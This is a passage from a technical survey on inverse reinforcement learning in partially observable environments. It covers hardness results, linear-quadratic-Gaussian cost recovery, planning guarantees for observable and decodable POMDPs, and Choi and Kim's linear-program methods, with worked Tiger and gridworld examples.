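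The observer can work out the answer for the revealed message. This answer is equally often $\alpha$ and its opposite, so it looks like a fair coin toss whatever $\alpha$ is. To interpret it, the observer would have to know whether the answer for the other message was different, but that message is still encrypted. More episodes don't help, because each one uses new keys and new messages. An observer who took over from the expert and could only guess $\alpha$ would average 1.25.

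The full construction adds an adversary that tries to predict the expert's messages and choices, and penalises the expert when a prediction is correct. This gives the expert a reason to choose at random. Without the penalties, an expert with several equally good options could signal the value of $\alpha$ through the one it chooses.

An observer with unlimited computing power could learn the bit from one episode by breaking the encryption. If the two answers differ, $\alpha$ is the answer for the revealed message. If they are the same, $\alpha$ is the opposite answer. Unlike in the cases where many rewards fit equally well, the behaviour determines this part of the reward, so the only obstacle to learning it is the computation required.

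Two differences from Choi and Kim's problem limit the comparison. First, the bit affects the choice of questions as well as the expert's reward, so the observer does not fully know the transition function. Second, the environment is defined by a short program, whereas Choi and Kim's algorithms work from a list of states. A full list would include every possible key and message, so an algorithm given time proportional to the list's length could break the encryption by trying every key.

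An MDP can also be hard to solve when its description is much shorter than its full list of states. Lusena and colleagues consider MDPs described by $n$ yes-or-no features, which have $2^n$ states. They prove that approximating the best policy to within a fixed amount is EXP-hard for these MDPs, even though the agent sees every feature. The advantage of MDPs in the table therefore depends on measuring difficulty relative to the number of states.

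### Are the hard cases contrived?

Critics of the cryptographic argument object that it depends on an environment built to defeat the observer. People do not usually hide their goals behind encryption, and we can learn little about ordinary environments from one designed to penalize the expert for being predictable. NP-hardness also often matters less than it first seems. Programs solve many large logic puzzles of the kind described above, and delivery companies accept routes that are close to the shortest.

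One reply is that computational limits often hold people back even when nobody is working against them. For example, nobody has a program that can quickly solve any logic puzzle, though one would transform engineering and mathematics. Another is that hard cases need not be rare. Impagliazzo and Levin showed that if secure cryptography is possible, some NP problems are hard even on instances drawn almost uniformly at random. The first proof that something is impossible also often uses an extreme example, because those are the easiest to analyse. In milder environments, an observer might learn only part of the reward.

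The observer could also get around the cryptographic result if it could sometimes take the expert's place without the environment detecting the switch. It could act as if $\alpha$ were 0, then as if $\alpha$ were 1, and compare what happens with what happens when the expert acts, which would plausibly reveal the bit. If the environment can tell who is acting, it can always choose questions with different answers when the observer is in control, so the observer learns nothing.

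The critics are right that the construction doesn't show how often hard cases occur. But it does rule out a guarantee that covers every environment in which an expert can act efficiently. Any guarantee must therefore be limited to a specified class of environments, which should be broad enough to include realistic tasks. For POMDPs, the most direct way to define such a class is to restrict how the state is hidden.

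## Models in which hidden state does not make the task hard

A task can be easy even when the agent has infinitely many policies and a continuum of possible beliefs. The standard example is linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, a POMDP with continuous states, actions and observations. Its optimal policy takes little computation to find.

### Linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic cost

Suppose a skipper wants to keep a boat on a straight line. Let $x_t$ be the boat's distance from the line in metres, $u_t$ the distance the skipper moves it, and $y_t$ the reading from a position sensor:

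$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + \text{drift}, \qquad y_t = x_t + \text{sensor error}.$$

The drift and the sensor error are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variances of 1 and 2. The reward at each step is $-(x_t^2 + 6u_t^2)$, and the skipper wants the highest average reward over a long run. The general model has the same form, with vectors and matrices in place of these numbers.

If the skipper's belief starts Gaussian, it stays Gaussian, so a mean and a variance (in several dimensions, a covariance matrix) describe it completely. The Kalman filter updates both. Moving the boat shifts the mean by $u_t$, and the drift adds 1 to the variance. If the variance is then $v$, a new reading moves the mean a fraction $K = v/(v+2)$ of the way towards the reading and reduces the variance to $(1-K)v$. After a few steps, the variance settles at 2 before each reading and 1 after it, so $K = 0.5$.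 If the mean is then 3 and the skipper moves the boat by −1, the mean becomes 2. A sensor reading of 5 then moves it to 3.5.

The variance follows this cycle regardless of the readings or the skipper's actions, so no action gives better information than another. In Tiger, by contrast, the agent has to decide whether hearing another roar is worth the penalty for listening.

This is why the separation principle holds. As Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, explain, the best estimator and the best controller can be computed independently. The skipper should steer as if the mean were the boat's true position. If the position were visible, the lowest future cost from $x$ would be $cx^2$ plus a term that does not depend on $x$, where

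$$c = 1 + \frac{6c}{c+6}, \qquad u = -Lx, \qquad L = \frac{c}{c+6}.$$

This gives $c = 3$ and $L = 1/3$, so a skipper whose belief about the position has a mean of 3 moves the boat by −1. The average cost is 4 per step, compared with 3 if the position were visible. If the variance of the sensor's error rises to 6, the average cost rises to 5 and $K$ falls to 1/3, but $L$ does not change.

Two numbers, $K$ and $L$, therefore describe an optimal policy over a continuum of beliefs. The forward problem is not necessarily hard, even when there are infinitely many policies and beliefs are continuous.

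### Recovering the cost

The inverse problem is just as short here. An observer who knows the model and sees the readings can run the same filter and divide the skipper's actions by the means to find $L$. If the cost is $x^2 + ru^2$ with $r$ unknown, the equations above rearrange to

$$r = \frac{1-L}{L^2},$$

which gives 6 when $L = 1/3$. The observer doesn't need to compare any policies.

The answer is unique only because the weight on $x^2$ is fixed at 1. A cost of $2x^2 + 12u^2$ produces the same steering, and *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* (2025) describes this scaling as the classic ambiguity in the fully visible case. Larger models can be more ambiguous because, with five state variables and one control, $L$ has five entries but the cost matrices have sixteen.

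Researchers who study human movement usually know where a person's hand was but not what the person perceived. In the boat example, suppose the observer likewise sees only the true positions and actions, and assumes that the skipper saw those positions too. The best-fitting $L$ is then about 0.21, and the observer infers an $r$ of about 17 instead of 6, mistaking the skipper's caution about a noisy sensor for a dislike of steering.

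Straub and Rothkopf deal with this by averaging over everything the person might have perceived. They applied the method to three people who had used a mouse to follow a blurred blob moving at random. These people had also judged the blob's position in a conventional perception test, which separately measured their visual uncertainty. In the five clearest conditions, the uncertainty estimated with a model of perception alone was on average 3.46 times the conventional measure. The ratio fell to 2.39 with a model that also included a penalty for effort, variability in movement and possibly mistaken beliefs about the blob.

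The fuller model also estimated how much each person disliked effort, and suggested that two of the three expected the blob to keep some velocity, although it kept none. The conventional test cannot confirm those estimates, because it measures only perception. The evidence for them is that the method recovered known parameters in simulations and that the fuller model fit the tracking data much better.

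The separation principle fails when noise grows with the size of a movement or a stimulus, as it does in people. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, handle this case with an approximate solver that alternately improves the filter and the controller. In simulated arm movements with three unknown costs, the typical error was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 1.766 when they ignored the growth in noise. They also applied the method to recordings of a monkey reaching for targets, and the inferred costs reproduced its movements well, although nobody knows the monkey's true costs.

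Each candidate cost function requires solving the forward problem again. That took about a second on an ordinary computer in 2021, which is acceptable for three parameters but slow for many.

Reward learning for linear-Gaussian models is an established subject. Schultheis and colleagues cite a 2014 method by Priess, Choi and Radcliffe that recovers the costs and noise levels from a known controller and filter. This task resembles Choi and Kim's problem with a known policy. Later work includes *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models* (2022) and, for non-linear systems, *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023).

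### Observations that distinguish beliefs

Few models with a finite number of states have so convenient a structure. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, instead restrict how much the observations may hide, and allow any transitions. Let $P(z \mid b)$ be the probability of observing $z$ when the state is drawn from belief $b$. A POMDP is $\kappa$-observable, for some $\kappa > 0$, if at every step

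$$\sum_z \big|P(z \mid b) - P(z \mid b')\big| \;\ge\; \kappa \sum_s \big|b(s) - b'(s)\big| \quad \text{for all beliefs } b \text{ and } b'.$$

Beliefs that differ a lot must therefore lead to noticeably different observations. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise satisfies this condition with $\kappa = 0.5$. A roar in Tiger satisfies the condition with $\kappa = 0.7$, but Tiger as a whole is not observable because the agent learns nothing about the tiger's new position after opening a door.

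Hidden state can still make the task hard when every pair of states has different observation distributions. Suppose there are four states and four observations, and each state produces two of the observations with equal probability. State 1 produces $a$ or $b$, state 2 produces $c$ or $d$, state 3 produces $a$ or $c$, and state 4 produces $b$ or $d$. Any two states are easy to tell apart. But an agent that considers states 1 and 2 equally likely expects the same observations as one that considers states 3 and 4 equally likely, so $\kappa$ is zero. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can still take close to exponential time when only pairs of states have to differ. Their proof relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve.

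Observability makes old information matter less over time. For example, if a tiger never moves and roars after every action, an agent who starts with a belief of 0.5 in each side has an average belief in the correct side of about 0.75 after one roar, 0.95 after five and 0.993 after ten. By then, it hardly differs from an agent who knew where the tiger was from the start. Golowich and colleagues show that in any observable POMDP with $S$ states, the expected gap between two such agents' beliefs after $t$ steps is at most about $S(1-\kappa^4)^t$.

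An agent can therefore do nearly as well with a short window of recent actions and observations. This explains why the five-node controller lost so little in the guessing version of Tiger, even though acting exactly optimally there requires unlimited memory. The window only has to grow with the logarithm of the problem's size and of the accuracy required.

For $A$ actions, $O$ observations and $H$ steps, with each reward between 0 and 1, the algorithm finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in time

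$$H\,(OA)^{\,C\log(SH/\epsilon)/\kappa^4},$$

where $C$ is a constant. This is quasi-polynomial time, because the exponent grows only with a logarithm. For a size of $n = 64$, for example, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about 69 billion, while $2^n$ is about 18 billion billion. But halving $\kappa$ multiplies the exponent by 16, so the guarantee is weak when the observations are poor.

If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm can do much better. Golowich and colleagues show that the hypothesis rules out any running time of the form $(SAHO)^{o(\log(SAHO/\epsilon)/\kappa)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $\log(SAHO/\epsilon)/\kappa$. Planning in observable POMDPs is therefore harder than planning in MDPs, but easier than the worst case for general POMDPs. The proofs of worst-case hardness rely on hiding something that the observations reveal too late or not at all.

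### Reachable beliefs that a short list can cover

In other models, the agent can reach only a small part of the belief space. A cover is a list of beliefs such that every belief the agent can reach under any policy is close to one on the list. Hsu, Lee and Rong showed in 2007 that approximate planning is feasible when a small cover exists at the required accuracy.

Tiger has infinitely many reachable beliefs, but each is within 0.01 of one of seven beliefs. These seven are the beliefs for a lead of up to three roars on either side. A lead of three roars raises the belief to 0.995, so further roars can add only 0.005.

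Observability does not guarantee a small cover. Golowich and colleagues give an example in which every cover is exponentially large, and their own shorter list of beliefs approximates the agent's belief only on average. Tiger has a small cover even though it is not observable.

### Guessing the state from one observation

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) widens the observable class. A POMDP is $\rho$-decodable if some rule, possibly randomized, can guess the state from the latest observation alone and be right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state is. The four-state example above is 0.5-decodable, since each observation can come from only two states and the rule can choose evenly between them.

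The planning algorithm uses the fact that, over a long enough window, at least one guess was almost certainly right. If the agent knew which one, it could ignore everything earlier and compute its belief from that point. It doesn't know, so it keeps a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess. From these probabilities and the recent history, it can closely approximate its belief. Unlike in observable POMDPs, the distant past may still matter, but these few probabilities summarise its influence.

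The running time is quasi-polynomial for any fixed $\rho$:

$$\text{poly}(\text{input size})\left(\frac{C_1AOSH}{\epsilon}\right)^{C_2\log(C_3H/\epsilon)/\rho}.$$

Every $\kappa$-observable POMDP is at least $\kappa^2/9$-decodable. Dobson and colleagues also show that finding the best $\kappa$ for a given model is NP-hard in the worst case, while a linear program finds the best $\rho$ quickly:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{maximise } \quad & \rho \\ \text{subject to } \quad & \sum_z P(z \mid s)\,D(s \mid z) \ge \rho \quad \text{for every state } s, \\ & \sum_s D(s \mid z) = 1, \quad D(s \mid z) \ge 0. \end{aligned}$$

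Here $D(s \mid z)$ is the probability of guessing $s$ after observing $z$. Adding up the first set of constraints shows that $\rho$ is at most the number of observations divided by the number of states, so a model with 100 states and two observations has a $\rho$ of at most 0.02. Guessing at random achieves $1/S$, so a $\rho$ of 0.5 in a model with two states is no better than chance.

Even a good $\rho$ does not make the algorithm practical. The proof uses a window of

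$$w = \frac{2}{\rho}\log\frac{4H^2}{\epsilon}$$

steps, rounded up. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a task of 1,000 steps needs a window of 71. If the four-state example had three actions, the algorithm's bound would allow for $48^{71}$ recent histories, or about $10^{119}$. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem, and nobody should read it as a running time.

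The other recent class, posterior-deterministic POMDPs, is decidable rather than tractable, because the required planning depth may be doubly exponential.

### From planning to learning the reward

The results on observable POMDPs, small covers and decodable POMDPs are about planning with a known reward. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) extends the result on observable POMDPs to an agent that does not know the model. That agent still receives its rewards as it acts, so this is ordinary reinforcement learning rather than IRL.

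Still, an observer can use these planners as subroutines to check candidate rewards. Whether a model is observable or decodable, or has a small cover, does not depend on the reward, so a model that qualifies under one candidate qualifies under all of them. If the planner's policy earns more than the expert's under a candidate reward, the comparison gives a linear inequality that excludes that candidate. Otherwise, the expert is within $\epsilon$ of optimal for that reward. Each check takes quasi-polynomial time for observable and decodable models but is PSPACE-hard in general.

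This follows from the planning bounds and is not a separate theorem about rewards. It needs a small extension, because both quasi-polynomial theorems assume the reward depends on the observation, while Choi and Kim's reward depends on the hidden state and the action. The proofs should carry over, since a small change in belief causes only a small change in expected reward. Rewards must also be rescaled to between 0 and 1, which makes $\epsilon$ an error relative to their full range. For Tiger, whose rewards run from −100 to +10, an error of 0.1 in the original units becomes less than 0.001.

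The linear-Gaussian case is different because it also requires the cost to be quadratic. An observer who uses it has therefore already assumed the form of the cost. If the agent's true cost includes a sudden jump or a fixed penalty, the method will return the best quadratic approximation.

Inverse methods also exist for stopping problems, in which an agent gathers evidence and decides only when to stop and what to conclude. Krishnamurthy covers methods that reconstruct the costs of continuing and stopping, with examples from hypothesis testing, search and detecting sudden changes.

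Easy planning does not make the reward any less ambiguous. The zero reward still explains every policy in all of these finite models.

### Testing a model before choosing a method

The observer can check most of these conditions without knowing anything about the reward, if the transition and observation probabilities are available. If they are not, Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* how to estimate them from random exploration under certain rank conditions, although their method cannot always separate states that produce the same observations.

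The first check is whether the model is continuous, with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, and whether a quadratic cost is plausible. If so, an inverse linear-Gaussian method is the obvious choice. If the noise grows with the size of movements or stimuli, the observer needs a version of the method that allows for this.

For a finite model, the next step is to look for a small cover. The search starts with a list containing only the initial belief and computes every belief that can follow it after one action and observation. It adds each new belief to the list unless that belief is within a chosen distance of one already there, then repeats from the beliefs it added. If the list stops growing while still short, planning on those beliefs is promising. For Tiger with a distance of 0.01, the list stops growing at seven beliefs.

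The procedure can stop too early because it does not follow the beliefs it leaves out. For example, if listening in Tiger is only 65% accurate, the procedure stops with 15 beliefs. The highest is 0.987, but long runs of roars lead to beliefs more than 0.01 above that. Repeating the search with a smaller distance shows whether the list is stable.

If the list keeps growing, the next step is to solve the linear program for $\rho$ separately for each action's observations, take the smallest result, and then compare the window $w$ with the length of the task. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a task of 20 steps would need a window of 39, so the theorem gives no advantage over remembering everything. The bound is pessimistic, so it also helps to plan with windows of two, three and four steps under several plausible rewards. If the value soon stops rising, a short memory may be enough in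 practice, though a longer window could still reveal a better policy.

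## Choosing a finite set of conditions when the expert's policy is known

Many POMDPs have none of these properties, but the observer may still have the expert's full controller, as with a hand-built dialogue system. Choi and Kim turn such a controller into a finite linear program by testing only beliefs that the expert reaches and only alternatives close to the expert's policy. In the counts below, $N$, $A$ and $Z$ are the numbers of nodes, actions and observations.

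### Where to test the reward

To find the beliefs, the observer begins at the starting belief $b_0$ and the controller's starting node, then follows the controller through the observations that can occur. The observer adds each belief to a list for the node at which it occurs. Choi and Kim write $B_n$ for the list at node $n$.

One of the test problems, 1d Maze, is a version of the four-square corridor described earlier in which moves always succeed. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary squares, and it moves right. If it doesn't see the goal, it must be in the second or the fourth square, with equal probability. It then moves right again and learns whether it is at the goal or at the right-hand end. After reaching the goal, it returns to a random ordinary square. The expert therefore holds only four different beliefs, and its controller has three nodes.

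Choi and Kim chose reachable beliefs because only the beliefs that arise under the optimal policy matter for solving a POMDP. Most approximate solvers of the time relied on the same idea. In a larger problem, the observer may have to sample runs of the controller, which will miss some rare beliefs.

### Changing one step of the policy

The simplest list of alternatives copies Ng and Russell's idea for MDPs. At some node, the agent departs from the controller once and then follows it again. In a POMDP a departure consists of an action $a$ and a rule $\sigma$ that names the next node after each observation. Its value at belief $b$ is

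$$V(a,\sigma,b) = \sum_s b(s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'}\sum_z T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,z)\,V(\sigma(z),s')\Big].$$

The reward passes if this never exceeds $V(n,b)$, the value of continuing as the expert does, at any belief in $B_n$. There are $A$ choices of action and $N^Z$ ways to assign next nodes, so each node has $A N^Z$ departures and the whole controller has

$$N \cdot A \cdot N^Z.$$

Choi and Kim illustrate this with two nodes, two actions and two observations. At each node the agent can take either action and then go to either node after each observation, which makes $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ departures, or 16 for both nodes. (One of the eight at each node is what the expert does anyway.)

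### Adding the nodes from one update

The formula for $V(a,\sigma,b)$ does not mention the node that the agent departed from. The 16 departures in the example are therefore the same eight plans counted twice. A shorter list treats each plan as a new node that the agent could enter from anywhere, which leaves

$$A \cdot N^Z$$

alternatives, or eight in the example. These are the nodes that a dynamic programming update creates when it works out the best first step, given known values for everything afterwards.

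The same nodes were used earlier to check a controller under a known reward. The justification is again Hansen's policy improvement theorem, from *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (1998). The theorem also guarantees that the update never makes the controller worse at any belief. Hansen had already shown how to interpret such an update as transforming one controller into another.

The proof that Choi and Kim reproduce resembles the argument about following a rival policy for $n$ steps in an MDP. Suppose a new node is at least as good as an old one in every state. Using the new node on the agent's first visit to the old one doesn't lower the value. The same holds for the first two visits, and for any number of visits, so the new node can replace the old one permanently. Keeping old nodes or adding more can't lower the value either. If the update produces only copies of existing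 nodes, the controller satisfies the optimality equation.

Choi and Kim present this list as a more systematic alternative to the list of one-step changes. It takes less computing but does not restrict the reward any further. Both lists test the same plans at the same beliefs, so their inequalities are identical once duplicates are removed.

### Changing one successor at a time

The number $N^Z$ grows exponentially with the number of observations. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995) encountered the same growth in the forward problem in *Efficient dynamic-programming updates in partially observable Markov decision processes*. They found exact updates intractable for general POMDPs and proposed the witness algorithm, which is efficient when the value function has few linear pieces.

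The algorithm is based on the witness theorem, which Kaelbling and colleagues state for policy trees and Choi and Kim restate for controllers. A node is useful if it beats all others at some belief. If the set of useful nodes found so far for an action is incomplete, changing a single successor of one of its nodes produces a node that beats the whole set at some belief.

It works because, once the action is fixed, the value of a plan, $V(a,\sigma,b)$, is the immediate reward plus one term for each observation, and each term depends only on the successor for that observation. So if changing several successors raises the total, at least one of those changes must raise it on its own.

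The observer therefore takes each of the expert's nodes and redirects one observation to another node. There are $N$ nodes, $Z$ observations and $N$ possible successors, so if the expert uses every action the list has at most

$$N^2 Z$$

entries. For the small example this bound is 8, but half of those changes put back the successor that was already there, which leaves the four that Choi and Kim draw. Actions that the expert never takes have no node to start from. For each of them the observer still has to generate all $N^Z$ nodes.

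The theorem assumes a search of the entire belief space for a witness, but Choi and Kim apply it only at sampled beliefs, where it guarantees less. Suppose the expert's node is worth 5.5 at some belief, and another action, with the successors that the expert gives it elsewhere, is worth 4 there. Changing either successor raises the value to 5, which is still below 5.5 and passes the test, but changing both raises it to 6. This reward would therefore be rejected using the full list of updated nodes but accepted using the single-successor list. This can't happen with the action that the expert takes at that belief, because the starting plan for that action is the expert's own.

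It is possible to avoid both the long list and this loss. The best successor after each observation can be chosen separately, so the observer can add an unknown $w_{b,a,z}$ for each sampled belief, action and observation, and require

$$\begin{aligned} w_{b,a,z} &\ge \sum_{s,s'} b(s)\,T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,z)\,V(n',s') \quad \text{for every node } n', \\ V(n,b) &\ge \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_z w_{b,a,z}. \end{aligned}$$

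These $A(NZ+1)$ inequalities allow exactly the same rewards as all $A N^Z$ comparisons at that belief. This version follows from the formula for $V(a,\sigma,b)$ and is not one of Choi and Kim's three methods. The exponential count comes from listing combinations of successors one by one, which hidden state does not require.

### The linear program

Whichever list $M$ of alternatives the observer uses, the program has the same form:

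$$\begin{aligned} \text{maximise } \quad & \sum_n \sum_{b \in B_n} \sum_{m \in M} \big[V(n,b) - V(m,b)\big] - \lambda \lVert R \rVert_1 \\ \text{subject to } \quad & V(n,b) \ge V(m,b) \quad \text{for every } n,\ b \in B_n \text{ and } m \in M, \\ & |R(s,a)| \le R_{\max} \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a. \end{aligned}$$

The objective favours large margins and sparse rewards, as in the program for MDPs. Choi and Kim use a slightly different sum of margins for the list of one-step changes.

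With the controller and the beliefs fixed, every $V(n,b)$ and $V(m,b)$ is linear in the rewards, so the problem is a linear program. In the Tiger problem, 75 updated nodes and five beliefs give 375 inequalities, some of them trivial.

If only the penalty $P$ for opening the tiger's door is unknown, these inequalities require it to lie between about 34 and 164. The lower limit comes from the belief of 0.85, where opening at once must not be better than listening again. The upper limit comes from 0.97, where one more listen must not be better than opening. Waiting for a lead of two roars is the best of all policies in this same range, so here the finite list rules out every penalty that a comparison with all policies would.

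### Five test problems

Choi and Kim tested the three methods on standard small POMDPs: Tiger, 1d Maze, a 5×5 grid in which the agent sees only adjacent walls, and two larger problems, Heaven/Hell and Rock Sample. In Heaven/Hell, one of two places gives +1 and the other −1, and the agent can find out which is which by visiting a priest. Their version of Rock Sample has a 4×4 map and three rocks.

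| Problem | States | Actions | Observations | Nodes | Beliefs reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1d Maze | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5×5 Grid World | 25 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 13 |
| Heaven/Hell | 20 | 4 | 11 | 18 | 19 |
| Rock Sample | 129 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 22 |

The next table gives the number of alternatives on each list, with the average computing time in seconds in brackets. The times are from 2011 and are only of historical interest, but the counts depend on the problems and have not changed.

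| Problem | One-step changes | Nodes from one update | Single-successor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 375 (0.07) | 75 (0.04) | 39 (0.03) |
| 1d Maze | 54 (0.02) | 18 (0.02) | 12 (0.02) |
| 5×5 Grid World | 4,096 (78.06) | 2,048 (3.00) | 1,044 (1.54) |
| Heaven/Hell | 4.63 × 10¹⁵ (did not run) | 2.57 × 10¹⁴ (did not run) | 3,260 (6.20) |
| Rock Sample | 32,768 (77.99) | 2,048 (19.20) | 634 (3.77) |

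Heaven/Hell shows most clearly the work the witness theorem saves. With 18 nodes and 11 observations, there are $18^{11}$ ways to assign successors, and only the single-successor method could handle the problem. Even at a million nodes per second, a program would need about eight years to generate the shorter of the other two methods' lists. The version with extra unknowns would need roughly 15,000 inequalities for the 19 beliefs, compared with about 62,000 for the single-successor list.

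The saving is smaller in the grid. The expert there only moves south and east, so 1,024 of the 1,044 nodes belong to the two directions it never takes. The times are also strangest in the grid, where the list of one-step changes has twice as many entries as the list of updated nodes but took 26 times as long. Both lists lead to the same inequalities, so the extra time probably comes from how the programs built and processed them.

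Once Choi and Kim had chosen a suitable sparsity weight, all the methods produced the same reward wherever they ran. For each of the five problems, Choi and Kim then computed an optimal policy for the learned reward, and this policy earned no more than the expert's under that reward. Omitting conditions therefore had no visible ill effect, although the check relied on an approximate solver that plans on reachable beliefs. Under the true reward, the new policy also matched the expert's in every problem except Rock Sample.

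Some of the learned rewards give little information about goals. In Heaven/Hell, the true reward depends only on reaching heaven or hell, but the learned one nearly copies the policy by giving +1 for moves along the expert's route, first to the priest and then to heaven.

The grid is also a weaker test of hidden state than it looks. The agent starts in a known corner and its moves never fail, so each of the 13 beliefs assigns probability 1 to a single cell. One lap takes nine steps, an odd number, so an expert that alternates between south and east starts its second lap in the other direction and passes through different cells.

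### How a wrong reward can pass

These inequalities are necessary but not sufficient conditions, so a reward that satisfies all of them may still be wrong. They therefore can't support Choi and Kim's claim, in a footnote to the experiments, that the programs should guarantee the expert's optimality for any sparsity weight, apart from the zero reward that results when the weight is too large.

An agent starts in room 1 of three rooms in a row and can stay or move to the next room at each step. To keep the example simple, the agent can see which room it is in. The discount factor is 0.75. The true reward is 1 for each step the agent stays in room 1, 0 for staying in room 2, 1.5 for each step in room 3, and −1 for each move. Staying in room 1 earns a discounted total of 4, while walking to room 3 and staying there earns only about 1.6. The expert therefore stays in room 1, and its controller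 needs only one node, which always chooses "stay".

Now suppose a candidate reward gives 0 for staying in room 1 and 10 for each step in room 3, with the rest unchanged. Under this reward the expert earns 0. The agent's only one-step change is to move once and then follow the controller, which keeps it in room 2 for a total of −1. This is less than the expert earns, so the candidate passes. But an agent that moved twice would earn 20.75, so the expert's behaviour would be far from optimal under this reward.

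The one-step tests miss this because the gain needs two changes, and the second happens in a room that the expert never enters. The expert who always opens the right-hand door in Tiger passes these tests for the same reason, except that the second change happens at a belief the expert never reaches.

A test in room 2 would reject both the candidate reward and the true one. The candidate fails because moving on earns 29 and staying earns nothing. Under the true reward, an agent in room 2 should also move on, for a total of 3.5, but the controller has no node that does this, because an expert who starts in room 1 never needs one. Choi and Kim restrict the tests to reachable beliefs because of missing nodes like this one, even though the restriction lets wrong rewards through.

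In this example, the objective would keep the program from selecting the bad candidate, because a high reward for staying in room 1 widens the margin. But if the observer already knew that staying in room 1 is worth nothing, the objective would not give this protection, and the inequalities would still not rule out a reward of 10 in room 3, even though that reward is impossible.

### The search for sufficient conditions

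No later work appears to give a finite list of conditions that is both necessary and sufficient for general POMDPs. The closest is by Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who study agents that gather evidence and decide when to stop. The observer watches the same agent in several environments where mistakes have different costs, and does not need to know how accurate the agent's sensor is. Let $\mu_m$ be the strategy that the agent uses in environment $m$ and $J(\mu_m,s_m)$ its expected cost when the stopping costs are $s_m$. In simplified form the condition is

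$$J(\mu_m,s_m) \le J(\mu_n,s_m) \quad \text{for all environments } m \text{ and } n.$$

Each strategy must do at least as well in its own environment as the strategies from the other environments would do there. This condition is sufficient only in a limited sense, because it compares the agent's strategies with each other and not with everything the agent could have done.

In Tiger, for example, suppose the agent opens a door after a lead of one roar in one environment and after a lead of two in another. The comparison requires a penalty of at most 34 in the first environment and at least 34 in the second. A penalty of 200 in the second environment passes this test, even though the agent would then earn more by waiting for a third roar. Observing a third environment where the agent waits for three roars would cap the second environment's penalty at 164. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy note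 that more environments shrink the set of possible costs.

They also say that checking a reward against all other policies is impossible without prior information about the value function. That is too strong for discounted problems, where a forward solver can check any one candidate reward to within a small error, given enough time. But we lack a short list of conditions that covers all candidates at once. In 2025 Krishnamurthy still described the POMDP case as having a continuum of policies, and Choi and Kim's test as a check at finitely many beliefs.

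Another route is to treat the POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) use linear duality to give necessary and sufficient conditions for a cost to be feasible in an MDP with continuous states. As in Kim and colleagues' small program for finite MDPs, an unknown function $v$ bounds what any policy can earn. Kamoutsi and colleagues do not treat POMDPs, but the belief-state MDP of a finite POMDP appears to meet their continuity assumptions. In that case, $v$ would be a function on the whole belief space, with an inequality for every belief and action. To make the problem computable, they restrict $v$ to combinations of known functions and sample the inequalities, which gives guarantees that hold with high probability.

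For POMDPs, the convexity of the optimal value also leads to a finite condition that is sufficient but not necessary. The argument is derived here and is not a published IRL method. Choose a finite set $G$ of beliefs that includes the starting belief and every corner of the belief space. Any other belief is then a weighted average of beliefs in $G$, and because the optimal value bends only upwards, its value there is at most the same average of the values in $G$. Let $c_h(b)$ be the weight on belief $h$ in the average that gives $b$. The observer looks for rewards and numbers $v(g)$ with

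$$v(g) \ge \sum_s g(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_z P(z \mid g,a) \sum_{h \in G} c_h(g^a_z)\,v(h) \quad \text{for every } g \in G \text{ and } a.$$

Any such $v(b_0)$ is an upper bound on the value a policy can achieve from the start. If the expert's value equals this bound, no policy does better, so the reward is feasible. The condition is linear in the rewards and the numbers $v(g)$ because everything else in it is fixed in advance.

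In Tiger, the five beliefs that the expert reaches and the two beliefs that are certain are enough. With the true rewards, the bound at the starting belief is 1.93, which equals the value of the five-node controller, so 21 inequalities and one equation prove that the controller is optimal from that belief. In other problems, the same kind of set may be too coarse. The bound would then lie above the optimal value, and the program would reject rewards that fit, unless the observer added more beliefs or allowed the expert's value to fall slightly below the bound. Since checking a reward is PSPACE-hard, no polynomial-time method can find a good enough set for every POMDP unless P = PSPACE.

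## Learning from recorded behaviour

Observers are more likely to have a log of what the expert observed and did, such as test results and treatments from a hospital, than the expert's controller, which is seldom available. Choi and Kim use a loop to learn the reward from such records. The observer rebuilds the expert's beliefs, guesses a reward, solves the POMDP for that reward, compares the resulting policy with the records and adjusts the guess.

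In each round of this loop, the observer solves the POMDP to find the policy that earns the most reward under the current guess. That policy is the alternative most likely to show that the guess is wrong, so the observer does not need a list of alternatives in advance. The drawback is that the POMDP must be solved again in every round.

### From records to features

The observer first applies the belief update to each record. Suppose an expert in the Tiger problem listens twice, hears a roar from the left each time and then opens the right-hand door. As before, its belief that the tiger is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.85 after the first roar and to 0.97 after the second.

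As in the MDP version, the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For Tiger, three features are enough: listening, opening the prize door and opening the tiger's door. Their weights are the unknown rewards.

The observer may not know which door hid the tiger, so Choi and Kim average each feature over the belief:

$$\phi(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,\phi(s,a).$$

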